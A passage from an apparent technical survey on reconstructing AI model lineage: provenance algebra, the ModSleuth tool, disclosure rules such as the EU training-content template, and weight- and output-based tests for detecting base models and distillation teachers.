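where each symbol controls whether its score takes part. The expression equals 0.9 when all three answers are present and 0.8 when t is zero. A comparison between U's score and this maximum can then serve as a new symbol in the provenance of U's answer. It stays unresolved until someone specifies which answers are present. Attaching a separate annotation to each possible result could require exponentially many entries for sums, whereas these expressions grow only polynomially with the data.

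Sen and colleagues extended the treatment of such comparisons to any aggregate function, including those that depend on input order, and built it into ProvSQL, a provenance system for databases. Their general method enumerates the possible combinations of inputs, but they found faster algorithms for many conditions on counts, sums, minimums and maximums.

With these extensions, developers could calculate what a best-of-n dataset would have contained without T. They would need the losing answers and their scores, which is another reason to record rejected material. The calculation can't include answers that no model ever generated, such as any extra answers the developers would have sampled from U if they hadn't used T.

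### From the dataset to the trained model

Deleting a training pair leaves a model with slightly different weights, and a polynomial for M over its training pairs can't represent that change with either multiplication or addition. If the pairs count as jointly used, the polynomial is a product, and deleting any one of them removes the whole model. If they count as alternatives, the polynomial is a sum, and M remains until every pair is deleted.

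A model with a single weight, w, shows two further problems. Suppose w starts at 0 and each training example moves it halfway towards a target y:

w ← w + 0.5(y − w)

Example p has target 1, example q has target 0, and w starts at 0. Training on p and then q moves w to 0.5 and then back to 0.25. Training on q and then p leaves w at 0 and then moves it to 0.5. The two orders produce different models, but p·q and q·p are the same polynomial.

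Suppose the model shows some behaviour whenever w is above 0.4. It doesn't show this behaviour after training on p and then q, but if the developers delete q, w ends at 0.5 and the behaviour appears. Similarly, if Olmo 3's developers removed the safety answers that DeepSeek R1 wrote, the model would probably comply with more harmful requests, although nobody had added an example of doing so.

Monus could express the one-weight case as "p and not q". In principle, if the rest of the training procedure is fixed, each behaviour that a test can mark as present or absent corresponds to some true-or-false expression over the training examples. The difficulty is finding that expression. For a dataset, it follows from the pipeline's rules, because a join needs both of its parts and a merge needs only one. No comparable rule gives the behaviour of a large network from a list of its examples, so someone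 would have to train on different subsets and test the results. Twenty examples already have more than a million subsets.

This is why the polynomial describes how developers made the dataset, not what the model learned from it. J's responsibility of 1 means the training pair would not have been in the dataset without J's label. But the pair may have had no detectable effect on M's score of 0.70 for agreement with Democrats, perhaps because thousands of other pairs trained M in the same direction.

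Dataset provenance can rule out T's influence through a dataset in one situation, when every pair survives with t = 0 and the pipeline stores each pair only once. The dataset is then identical with or without T, so training on it with the same settings and random choices would produce the same model. If removing T does change the dataset, that doesn't prove T affected the model's behaviour, because a different dataset may still lead to the same behaviour.

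### Provenance carried through simple models

Wu, Tannen and Davidson (2020), in *PrIU*, carried provenance through training for two kinds of model. Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, and logistic regression turns such a sum into the probability of a category. Wu and colleagues give each training example a symbol and attach products of symbols to vectors of numbers. With four examples p, q, r and s, the final weights might be

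w = p²q * a + qr⁴ * b + ps * c

where a, b and c are vectors. To delete example r, they set r to zero and the other symbols to one, which leaves w = a + c.

Attaching numbers solves both problems in the one-weight model. If p comes before q, the result is

w = p * 0.5 − pq * 0.25

and if q comes first, it is w = p * 0.5. The two orders now have different expressions. In the first, setting q to zero raises w from 0.25 to 0.5, as it should.

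Such expressions would become enormous if written out in full, so PrIU doesn't store them. During the original training run, it saves the part of each update that depends only on the training examples. To delete some examples later, it repeats the updates with those examples' contributions subtracted. This was up to 100 times as fast as retraining, though only about 10% faster on sparse data, where most feature values are zero. Wu and colleagues also compared PrIU with influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. They found influence functions very inaccurate when several examples were removed at once.

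PrIU works because each update in linear regression has a simple form:

new weights = matrix × old weights + vector

Both the matrix and the vector are sums over examples, so an example's contribution can be subtracted. The update for logistic regression includes a nonlinear function, which Wu and colleagues approximated with a million short straight segments between −20 and 20. They proved that the resulting error is small.

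Large networks don't have this structure. An example's effect on the weights depends on the current weights through many nonlinear layers. Deleting an early example changes the weights, and therefore the effect of every later example, so the saved contributions are no longer the right ones to subtract. Logistic regression has a mild form of this problem. Part of the error that Wu and colleagues derive for it grows with the square of the fraction of examples removed, so that part is small for a handful of bad records but can be large for a teacher that wrote most of the answers. Their convergence proofs also need a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, and the loss of a deep network is not convex.

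PrIU would also need too much storage. For a model with m weights, it saves a matrix at each step that has m² entries before compression. With seven billion weights, that would be about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries per step. Even with the most extreme compression PrIU allows, it would store two numbers per weight at every step, equivalent to two copies of the model. Wu and colleagues left deep networks to future work.

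### What developers can still calculate

Developers can use the algebra to label training data regardless of what happens in the training run. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* describes security levels that run from public through confidential and secret to top secret. A derivation that uses several inputs together gets the strictest of their levels, and a result with alternative derivations gets the least strict level among them. Suppose the prompt x and U's answer are public, J's label is confidential and T's answer is secret. The derivation through T is then secret and the one through U is confidential, so the pair is confidential.

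Trust ratings could work the same way. Licences don't always fall into a single order from loose to strict, so a set of permitted uses is a better label. When an answer depends on several sources together, it keeps only the permissions they all share. When any one of them would be enough, it gets the permissions of all of them combined. A lawyer would have to decide whether U's identical answer frees the developers from the restrictions on T's.

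A pipeline could also enforce such labels while it builds the dataset. Summers proposes rules that check the individual products in a polynomial, for instance to stop a query from combining two sources without a consent record. Recording the full polynomials slows queries by anything from 20% to a factor of 10,000. Summers's system instead rewrites each query to include the check, which added almost no time in five database systems. It handles only monotone queries, so it would not yet cover a step that picks the best of several answers.

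The most practical use of provenance algebra is probably a recall after a judge proves faulty. Suppose J misread its rubric, and a second judge, K, had labelled some of the same answers.

| Pair | Polynomial | With j = 0 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁·j·t + x₁·j·u | 0 | relabel or remove |
| 2 | x₂·j·t + x₂·k·t | x₂·k·t | keep on K's approval |
| 3 | x₃·k·u | x₃·k·u | keep |

A search for every pair whose polynomial contains j would return the first two pairs, but only the first depends on J. The developers would have to search the discarded material for good answers that J wrongly rejected.

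After a training run, the only form of provenance that still makes sense is a set of contributing inputs, which doesn't show whether they were used together or as alternatives. In the running example, J's labels contributed to the weights of the reward model R, which scored every rollout in M's reinforcement learning. The recall therefore marks all of those scores as depending on J's labels, and can't show which of them were wrong. To find that out, the developers would have to retrain R on corrected labels and score the rollouts again.

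## How much of a real model's lineage can be reconstructed from public records?

Developers who need to recall a faulty judge's labels can search their own files, but outsiders have to work from what the company has published. That might include a technical report, cards describing the model and its datasets, and training scripts. Each document covers part of the pipeline, and different documents often use different names for the same model. Adhikesaven and colleagues spent many hours tracing one model by hand and still didn't get a reasonably complete graph of its lineage. In June 2026 they released ModSleuth, a system that automates the search.

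### How ModSleuth builds its graph

ModSleuth starts from one model release and uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to collect the official documents and sort them into batches by topic. The agent records every model and dataset mentioned in a batch, works out which names refer to the same thing, and then rereads the batch to find how the models and datasets relate. The system rejects any relation without a supporting passage. When documents conflict, for instance about which version of a model filtered some data, an audit stage examines the conflict and passes what it can't resolve to a person.

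Each model or dataset found this way can become the starting point for another search. A user can explore every branch level by level, follow one chain as far as it goes, or pursue only the most central ancestors at each level. *Tracing the Roots* describes a similar recursive search, but only for datasets.

ModSleuth counts a dependency as direct if it affects the target model's training or weights, however many steps removed it is. If a classifier filtered the target model's training data, for example, the data that trained the classifier is also a direct dependency. Some chains are eight steps long. A dependency is indirect if it influenced only the developers' decisions, such as a recipe they explicitly adopted. Baselines, ordinary citations and phrases like "following common practice" don't count.

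ModSleuth groups its relations into operations, each of which is one event in the pipeline, such as generating a set of preference pairs. Each relation has a plain-language description, a broad type and the passages that support it. Qwen3 32B both wrote preferred responses for Olmo 3 and graded its rollouts, so those two roles belong in separate operations. Adhikesaven and colleagues list thirteen types, including "generated_by" and "filtered_by", but none is specific to reward models or judges, so anyone looking for those roles has to search the descriptions.

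Vague names are a harder problem. A paper may refer to "Olmo 3 32B" where a script gives an exact checkpoint. Merging the two would hide the uncertainty, and treating them as unrelated would break the chain. ModSleuth therefore arranges each family's names in an identity lattice, with the family at the top, partly specified versions below it, and exact releases at the bottom. The reference in the paper attaches to

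{family: Olmo 3, size: 32B}

and moves down to the reasoning version only if another document supplies that detail. This is an honest way to store the evidence. But a researcher who wants to test an ancestor for a trait needs the exact release, and the public record may never identify it.

### What the search recovered

Adhikesaven and colleagues evaluated ModSleuth by counting the relations that a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could confirm. Claude read the cited pages, searched the web for corroboration and marked each relation as verified, refuted or unclear. The researchers couldn't measure what share of the true relations ModSleuth finds, because nobody has a complete dependency graph to compare with. The test covered four well-documented releases: Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, the Allen Institute's research model DR Tulu, and Hugging Face's small model SmolLM3. Four general-purpose systems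 attempted the same task from a single prompt.

| Verified relations | Olmo 3 | Nemotron 3 Super | DR Tulu | SmolLM3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 37 | 70 | 28 | 36 | 171 |
| Claude Code, one prompt | 91 | 78 | 37 | 69 | 275 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 87 | 75 | 44 | 77 | 283 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 59 | 156 | 46 | 53 | 314 |
| ModSleuth, one step from the model | 182 | 237 | 42 | 23 | 484 |
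| ModSleuth, the model's own search | 305 | 613 | 44 | 98 | 1,060 |
| ModSleuth, everything reachable | 481 | 1,023 | 62 | 127 | 1,654 |

The fairest figure to compare with the baselines is 1,060. The 1,654 also includes relations that ModSleuth found while tracing something else, and counts each shared relation once. Most of ModSleuth's lead comes from Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, whose pipelines have many stages. On DR Tulu, it found two fewer relations than GPT-5.5 Pro.

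"Verified" is a fairly weak guarantee here because Claude models did both the extraction and the checking (Claude Opus 4.7 checked the widest count), and the extractor and the checker might misread a passage in the same way. Adhikesaven and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using verifiers from other model families.

Of the 1,654 relations, 813 link a model to its training inputs, and 350 are operations on training data, such as generating, filtering or rewriting it. Only 28 link a model to one whose weights it inherited, so a family tree of checkpoints would leave out almost all of the relations. The other 463 are indirect. The number of relations is a poor guide to influence, because a base model that supplies all of a model's starting weights counts once, as does a model that removed a few examples from a small dataset.

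Between 75% and 82% of each model's relations led outside the developer's own organisation. Olmo 3's verified relations included 90 to outside models and 13 to the Allen Institute's own. Across the whole graph, Qwen models had a one-step training role for 167 other models and datasets, and Llama models for 157. Any trait shared by Qwen models could therefore enter many pipelines, and two models from unrelated companies might both have it because of Qwen.

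The evidence is also scattered. The full graph, which includes relatives of the four models as well as their ancestors, has 9,112 relations. Someone who read every paper and model card would still miss 23.5% of them, because the only evidence for those was in training code.

### Routes that could carry values

Many of these relations probably have little to do with values. A model that extracts text from PDFs, for example, is unlikely to affect M's politics. Teachers, reward models and judges are more likely to shape values, and ModSleuth found several of them only by combining documents.

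The Olmo 3 paper mentions Qwen3 32B as a judge. The training scripts use it in RL-Zero, the branch of Olmo 3 that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, to judge responses to prompts that have no checkable answer. Its preferences could matter there because the policy is rewarded for writing what Qwen3 32B prefers.

Nemotron 3 Super's reward model started from Qwen3, then learned from HelpSteer3, which contains human-annotated feedback, and from part of a public collection of human preferences between chatbots' answers. If Nemotron 3 Super turned out to favour some opinion, the reward model might have acquired that preference from Qwen3's weights or from the annotators, and the graph can't show which.

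Claude's contribution to DR Tulu is less certain. According to the main text of the DR Tulu paper, OpenAI models generated the training data. An appendix also lists records from Ai2 ScholarQA, a tool that answers questions from scientific literature. ScholarQA's code calls Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default, so Claude probably contributed to the answers that DR Tulu learned to imitate, though whoever produced the records could have changed the default.

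Reward models are also used to filter training data. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, which derives from Llama 3, scored or filtered part of the fine-tuning data for SmolLM2, SmolLM3's predecessor, so it helped determine which answers SmolLM2 could learn from. SmolLM2's model card doesn't show this. Some of the best evidence about Olmo 3's preference data is in file names. The paper describes the data in general terms, but the training script for the 32-billion-parameter instruct model lists datasets whose names refer to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

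Licences can also affect which teacher a developer chooses. The Allen Institute rebuilt SwallowMath, a recipe for rewriting mathematics data, with Qwen3 in place of Llama. Adhikesaven and colleagues see this as a deliberate move to a teacher with a more permissive licence. If Llama and Qwen3 differ on a trait, the switch could have changed that trait in models trained on the data as a side effect.

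### Why a short ancestry proves little

ModSleuth's graphs are a lower bound on the true lineage because it reads only official sources and doesn't infer private models, unreleased data mixtures or internal filters. This holds only if the declared relations are true, and a few, such as ScholarQA's default setting, may not be. Public files can also change after training. The Allen Institute later replaced some PDFs in the reproduction data for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with the text "[REMOVED]", so the published dataset no longer exactly matches the data used to train the model.

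Lower bounds are also a bad basis for comparing models, because a ranking by number of ancestors would favour the developers who disclose the least. ModSleuth found 409 ancestors for the instruct version of Olmo 3 and 17 for DR Tulu, but part of that gap comes from DR Tulu's thinner documentation. Adhikesaven and colleagues warn that a model such as Qwen3 may appear to have few or no dependencies because its developers disclose little. Similarly, if the developers of the judge J publish nothing about its training, the graph ends at J, and J looks as if it was built without help from any other model.

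In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared NVIDIA's Nemotron models with Alibaba's Qwen models. They used Google and Meta models as a comparison group because those have no documented Qwen weights, but did not treat them as verified-independent, since undisclosed links through data or teachers might still exist.

### What disclosure schemes ask for

Developers could close part of this gap if the standard forms had a place for this information. Chang and colleagues distinguish six kinds of supply-chain information. One of them, "model-mediated training influence", fits teachers, reward models and judges well, because it covers models that generate training data, labels, critiques or reward signals. They keep it separate from the ancestry of a model's weights, but the common disclosure schemes mostly don't separate the two.

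| Scheme | Teacher | Reward model or judge | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | free text | free text | free text |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | no dedicated field | no dedicated field | no dedicated field |
| EU template | yes, with exceptions | partly, as AI feedback | only for removing illegal content |

Developers decide whether to write a model card and what to include in it. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a survey of Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a card. Even a good card can leave out part of a model's lineage. NVIDIA states that its card for Nemotron 3 Super discloses all the pretraining datasets, but a reader has to open the reward model's own card to learn that the reward model started from Qwen3.

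SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for software bills of materials that now cover AI components. SPDX has fields for details including a model's type, application domain, limitations and energy use. Its AI profile requires exactly one concluded licence for each AI package, but doesn't require a record to name a teacher. CycloneDX can embed a model card and list a component's ancestors. That list could include R as an ancestor of M, but it has no standard way to show that R supplied scores rather than weights.

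The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage from pretraining to alignment. Providers that train "directly on the outputs of another AI model", including through distillation or AI feedback in reinforcement learning, must name any general-purpose model on the market that generated the data and link to that model's own summary if it has one. They must also give information about any other models they used for this, including their own unreleased ones. If every provider complied, a reader could follow the links from model to model, much as ModSleuth does.

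Several components that shape a model's values would still be missing. The synthetic data section excludes models that clean or enrich data. A later section covers measures against illegal content, including classifiers, but excludes data selection for other purposes. ModSleuth traced a classifier behind SmolLM3's mathematics data to ratings by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 mentions "educational content classifiers", but the template probably doesn't require the company to trace the classifiers' origins.

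Public datasets create a larger loophole. If synthetic data is in a public dataset, providers report it in the public datasets category, where they must name only datasets that exceed 3% of all the public data they used in that modality. Post-training datasets are usually tiny compared with a web crawl, so a provider could include a public file of all T's answers in a general description of "other" datasets without mentioning T.

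The template is ambiguous about reward models. Its reference to AI feedback suggests that R belongs in the summary, but the form then covers models that "generate" synthetic data, and a provider could decide that a model that only gives scores doesn't qualify. The form has no separate entry for C, the base model of R. The Commission also doesn't require the exact mix of sources, so a provider can name a teacher without disclosing how many answers it wrote. The Commission's stated aims centre on copyright, data protection and similar rights, which may explain why it asks so little about how one model shapes another.

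### What closed developers disclose

By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five summaries, none from a major provider. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The tracker in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but don't have one.

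OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the sources of synthetic data. It says that specialised internal and third-party models may also have generated examples for purposes including instruction following and safety. A researcher who found an unexpected trait in GPT-6 Astra could therefore test three of its likely teachers for the same trait. However, the summary doesn't name the third-party models, and any safety examples they generated could be among the most relevant to GPT-6 Astra's values.

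Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives less detail. It attributes the synthetic data to speech-to-text models, large language models and vision-language models, without naming any, and says that unreleased Anthropic models generated some of it. It also mentions preference data for reinforcement learning but not who or what supplied the preferences. Neither company's summary identifies a reward model or a judge.

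The AI Accountability Lab scores each part of a summary for transparency. Anthropic's section on synthetic and other data scored 51 out of 100 in the lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) assessment, and OpenAI's equivalent for an earlier model scored 93 in the *GPT-5.5* assessment. These scores measure how well a provider answered the template's questions, so a section can score high and still leave large gaps in the lineage. Overall transparency grades were C+ for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Pro, C for Claude Opus 5 and D+ for DeepSeek-V4. The record can be uneven, since DeepSeek-V4 received the lowest of these grades even though its technical report describes the distillation from specialist teachers in some detail.

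California also requires a disclosure. In its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, OpenAI confirms that it uses synthetic data to develop its systems, but only in general terms, so the disclosure is of almost no use for tracing a value to a particular teacher.

### Could signed records replace trust?

All of these documents depend on the developer's word. The Commission expects providers to fill in the template in good faith. Its AI Office can check whether they filled it in correctly, but won't check whether specific content went into training.

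A digital signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since. If developers signed a record of each stage as they finished it, including a hash of every input and output, they couldn't change the record unnoticed after a problem came to light, though they could still sign a false record in the first place.

An auditor can test some statements by repeating part of the work. Suppose the developers have signed a record of J's weights, prompt and settings, and of the pairs it labelled. The auditor draws 200 pairs at random and runs J on them again. If 2% of the recorded labels differ from the ones J would give, the chance of catching at least one is

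1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

This would take little compute compared with repeating the training run. It requires access to J and settings that make J's output repeatable, and it would not detect labels from another judge that agreed with J.

Omissions are harder to catch, because an auditor can't sample an entry that isn't there. A cryptographic proof of the whole training computation would help. It would show that the starting weights, the listed data and the recorded updates fully account for the final weights, which rules out an undeclared batch. Such proofs are demanding for large models, and they don't show who wrote the data, because a file of answers has the same hash whoever wrote it. Developers could attribute T's answers to human annotators, train on them, and still produce a valid proof that they had used exactly the data they listed.

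To close that gap, T's provider would have to sign each answer as T generates it, and the developers would have to keep the signatures. Every earlier link would also need signed records. These records would still miss some influences, such as a judge that helped developers choose between two finished models, because that choice happens outside both training runs. Chang and colleagues suggest a more modest approach. Buyers could require a model bill of materials and combine it with technical checks of the model.

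## Can an undeclared ancestor be detected from the model itself?

Technical checks look for traces of an ancestor in the finished model. Some compare two models' weights and can find a base model that the developers reused. Others compare what the models write, which requires less access and can sometimes reveal a teacher. Both kinds measure how similar the two models are and compare the result with the similarity between unrelated models.

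### Comparing weights

A layer of a neural network contains thousands of hidden units in an arbitrary order. Shuffling the units along with their connections doesn't change what the layer computes, so there is no reason to expect two networks that start from separate random weights to have similar units in the same positions. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights but leaves each unit where it was.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models started from independent random weights. For each layer, the test finds the best one-to-one pairing between the two models' units and measures how closely that pairing follows the units' original order. If the starting weights were independent, every pairing is equally likely, so the test can give an exact p-value, the probability of a match at least that close by chance. Among 21 models with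 the Llama 7B architecture, all 69 related pairs had p-values of practically zero, even though one of the models, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion tokens after starting from its parent's weights. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, descends from Llama 2 70B.

Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues have a second test for this case. It pairs the units of two models using one set of weights in a layer, then again using another set from the same layer, and checks whether the pairings match. The test doesn't give exact p-values, but it works across different architectures. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had supplied the layers of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

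Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, look at the change that fine-tuning made. They take a suspected parent P, a suspected child C and the weights θ₀ from which P itself started, and construct a third network:

weights of the third network = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

The third network represents what C lost or altered. If C descends from P, the combined behaviour of C and the third network should account for P's behaviour. For language models, the researchers put the same questions to all three, turn the responses into vectors, and train a small network to combine the vectors from C and the third network and compare the result with P's. In a family of Llama 3.1 8B models, the test detected 97% of true relationships and wrongly flagged 2% of the other pairs. For a Qwen2.5 1.5B family, the figures were 99% and 1%.

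The score also falls as the ancestor becomes more distant. In families of image classifiers, typical scores were about 0.85 for a parent, 0.55 for a grandparent and 0.4 for a great-grandparent, while unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2.

Weight tests are much weaker at finding teachers. Zhu and colleagues count a student as independent of its teacher if it started from its own random weights, because text doesn't carry the positions of hidden units. Shang and colleagues distilled a stolen image classifier into a network with a different architecture, then distilled that copy back into the original architecture so they could test it. Detection fell from 99% to 76% for their best copy and to 36% for their worst.

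### Comparing outputs

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, need only the models' replies. To test whether a model g is a fine-tuned version of a model f, they proceed as follows:

1. Draw random short prompts whose next token is hard to guess.
2. Record each model's most likely next token, and calculate μ, the share of prompts on which f and g agree.
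3. Calculate the same share, μᵢ, for g and each of several control models, which should resemble f in purpose but not be ancestors of g.
4. For each control, test the null hypothesis that μ ≤ μᵢ, meaning that g agrees with f no more often than with the control.
5. Report descent only if the data reject all of these hypotheses.

Suppose g agrees with f on 400 of 1,000 prompts, and with three controls on 330, 300 and 250. A z-test, which compares two proportions, gives p ≈ 0.0006 for the closest control and far smaller values for the other two. Because running three tests raises the chance of a false positive, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05. All three pass, so the test indicates descent. If g had agreed with the closest control on 380 prompts, that p-value would have been about 0.18, and the test would not have indicated descent.

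The correction keeps the risk of a false rejection at 5%, but this covers only luck in the choice of prompts. Two models can really be alike for some reason other than descent, and no significance level protects against that. Nikolić and colleagues measured the overall error rates on public models. These are the results for a benchmark of models with fewer than a billion parameters, where the test had to pick the parent from a list:

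| Prompts per model | Reported parents that were correct | True parents found |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 92% | 77% |

Testing with more prompts identifies more parents but makes the reports slightly less reliable, because the test starts to pick up weaker resemblances that have other causes. The choice of controls affects reliability far more. With only four controls picked at random, fewer than 10% of the reported parents on this benchmark were correct. The benchmark includes medical and coding models, and two coding models may agree often because both write code. If the control were a general-purpose model, that agreement would look like evidence of ancestry.

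### Identifying a teacher

Nikolić and colleagues looked for models made from a parent model by fine-tuning and similar adaptations, which still resemble the parent in most respects. A student that started from an unrelated base model shares only the teacher's text with its teacher.

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained GPT-2 students on the outputs of five larger models and tried to identify each student's teacher. Similarity of wording was almost useless, as was comparing how probable the student's text was under each teacher. Grammatical patterns worked better. A simple classifier trained on the most common sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb, identified the right teacher roughly 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

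That is well above chance, but too unreliable to support an accusation. The classifier also always picks one of its five candidates, so it would pick the wrong model if the real teacher weren't among them. Wadhwa and colleagues add that further fine-tuning, or several teachers with similar outputs, could make the teacher harder to identify.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, also found identification from the student alone unreliable. Their solution is to compare the student with an earlier checkpoint of the same line, the reference. They have each candidate teacher answer a set of prompts, then calculate

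score = loss under the reference − loss under the student

where the loss is the same as in fine-tuning but averaged per token, so a lower loss means more predictable text. Suppose T's answers have a loss of 1.2 under the reference and 0.9 under the student, and U's have 0.8 and 0.7. The student finds U's answers more predictable, but so did the reference, perhaps because U writes plainly. Training made T's answers more predictable by 0.3 and U's by only 0.1, so the method picks T.

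The researchers tested this on 19 students they had distilled themselves, with four candidate teachers. The student's loss alone identified the right teacher for two of the 19, which is worse than guessing. The difference between that loss and the reference identified the right teacher for all 19. It also identified DeepSeek R1, out of ten candidates, for all seven public models known to have learned from it.

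These results depend on favourable conditions. When Rawat and colleagues hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, accuracy on the public models fell to zero. This is a serious limitation because some companies show users only a summary of a model's reasoning. The choice of reference can matter just as much. For Llama students of GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy was 100% with an instruction-tuned reference and 0% with a plain base model. The method also needs the probabilities that the student gives to a supplied text, so it can't be used through an interface that returns only words. All the controlled students had one teacher and no training after it. M in the running example went through reinforcement learning after it learned from T, and the experiments don't show whether T would still be detectable.

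Establishing that any candidate was the teacher at all is harder. Rawat and colleagues require the top candidate to beat the runner-up by more than a set threshold. They must reject the null hypothesis that the true margin is no larger than this threshold on two separate sets of prompts, and both sets must point to the same teacher. The test confirmed 13 of the 19 true relationships, but only one of the seven involving Llama 3.3 70B. They then removed the true teacher from the list to see whether the test would name a wrong one. It never did when they had set the threshold using other students of the same teacher, but it did in five of 19 cases when they had used only other teachers. An auditor investigating a new teacher would usually have to set the threshold the second way.

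Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models of unknown parentage. For QwQ-32B, which Qwen released in March 2025, they used the November 2024 preview version as the reference. DeepSeek's R1, released between the two, ranked well ahead of the other candidates. For R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview both ranked near the top. The researchers call these results preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling American models.

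Other approaches need models trained in advance for comparison. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, compares a suspect model with a set of specially trained "shadow" models. Single examples barely distinguished distilled models from independent ones, but pooling the evidence across examples separated them perfectly. With M shadow models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1), so reaching 0.01 requires 99 of them. The signal weakened when the teacher paraphrased its own reasoning, and weakened further when a Mistral model paraphrased it instead.

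A teacher's owner can also watermark its outputs in advance by slightly biasing token choices in a secret pattern. In a *Watermark Basins* (2026) experiment with students trained on low-randomness output, the detector still flagged every student when the pattern used a one-token window, and about half when it used a three-token window. Watermarking can't help detect training on text the teacher generated before the watermark was added.

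### Tracing single sentences

*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines which parts of a student's answer came from a teacher that is already known. It calculates the probability of each sentence in a distilled model's reasoning under three models: the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. A sentence's probability is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so long sentences don't score lower just for being long.

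| Pattern | Label |
|---|---|
| all three probabilities are close | shared |
| teacher's is clearly higher than the original student's | teacher |
| original student's is clearly higher than the teacher's | student |
| those two are close, but the distilled student's differs | boosted |

A sentence would count as a teacher sentence if, for example, its probability were 0.6 under the teacher, 0.2 under the original student and 0.7 under the distilled model. In three public distilled models, teacher and boosted sentences together averaged more than 70% on mathematics and science questions. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the model analyses the question and plans.

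The boosted category matters for tracing values because distillation can strengthen a habit the student already had, in which case calling the teacher its source would be misleading. The labels also can't establish which model was the teacher. The investigator has to supply a candidate, and any model that assigns a sentence a higher probability than the original student did would be identified as its source.

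### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and improve their own models (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026).

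The evidence came from account and usage records. Such records can show that someone collected Claude's answers, which no test of a finished model can do, but not which model learned from those answers or how much.

In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported that Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation was common across the industry and that the accusation was meant to hold back China's progress. His quoted remarks do not address the account figures.

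A test like Rawat's could add to the evidence if the accused company has published the weights of both the suspected model and an earlier version. Anthropic might have an advantage over an outside auditor, because its logs could contain the exact answers that the accounts received.

### Ancestors that leave no text or weights

In the running example, the tests would reach only some of M's ancestors.

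| Ancestor | What reached M | Test that might find it |
|---|---|---|
| B, base model | weights | comparison of weights or outputs |
| T, teacher | answers to imitate | comparison with an earlier checkpoint |
| R, reward model | scores | none of those above |
| C, base of R | only R's scores | comparison of C's weights with R's, if R is public |
| J, judge | only R's scores | none of those above |

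A judge that only ranks or filters answers may be impossible to identify from the finished model. Suppose judge J discards half of teacher T's answers and model M learns from the rest. T wrote all the text M learned from, so a successful test would identify T. J affected M only by choosing which answers to keep, so even a perfect test of M couldn't distinguish J from another judge that made the same choices. An auditor might find that M shares J's preferences, but M could have got them elsewhere.

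Similarly, if T writes the answers and another model rephrases them, Rawat and colleagues don't know which of the two models their method would identify.

### Relatives that look like ancestors

Even a strong resemblance between two models may not mean that one descends from the other. If both were fine-tuned from the same base, Zhu's test will correctly show that they aren't independent, but it won't show that neither descends from the other. Release dates can rule out some directions of descent, but not with certainty, because a model may descend from an unreleased checkpoint of a model released later.

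Shared training data can also make unrelated models look related. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compares a model's true descendants with impostors that started from different random weights and then continued training on the same text. Several existing fingerprints mostly tracked how similar the training data was, but a fingerprint based on quirks of the random starting weights identified the true descendants.

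Candidate teachers may be related to each other. When Rawat and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest as possible teachers. GPT-OSS may have learned from them, or all three may show the influence of o1. The test had no good reference checkpoint, and o1 would have scored lower because its reasoning is hidden.

Chang and colleagues identified the 100 models that behaved most like each Nemotron model and counted how many were Qwen models, which made up 14.9% of the catalogue. The share was 28.1% for Nemotron models built on Qwen weights, 3.9% for those built on Llama weights, and 20.4% for those built on NVIDIA's own weights. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which might explain why the last figure is above the catalogue average, but similar data from elsewhere might also explain it. In a separate comparison of weights, with a different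 catalogue, NVIDIA's own models showed no such excess.

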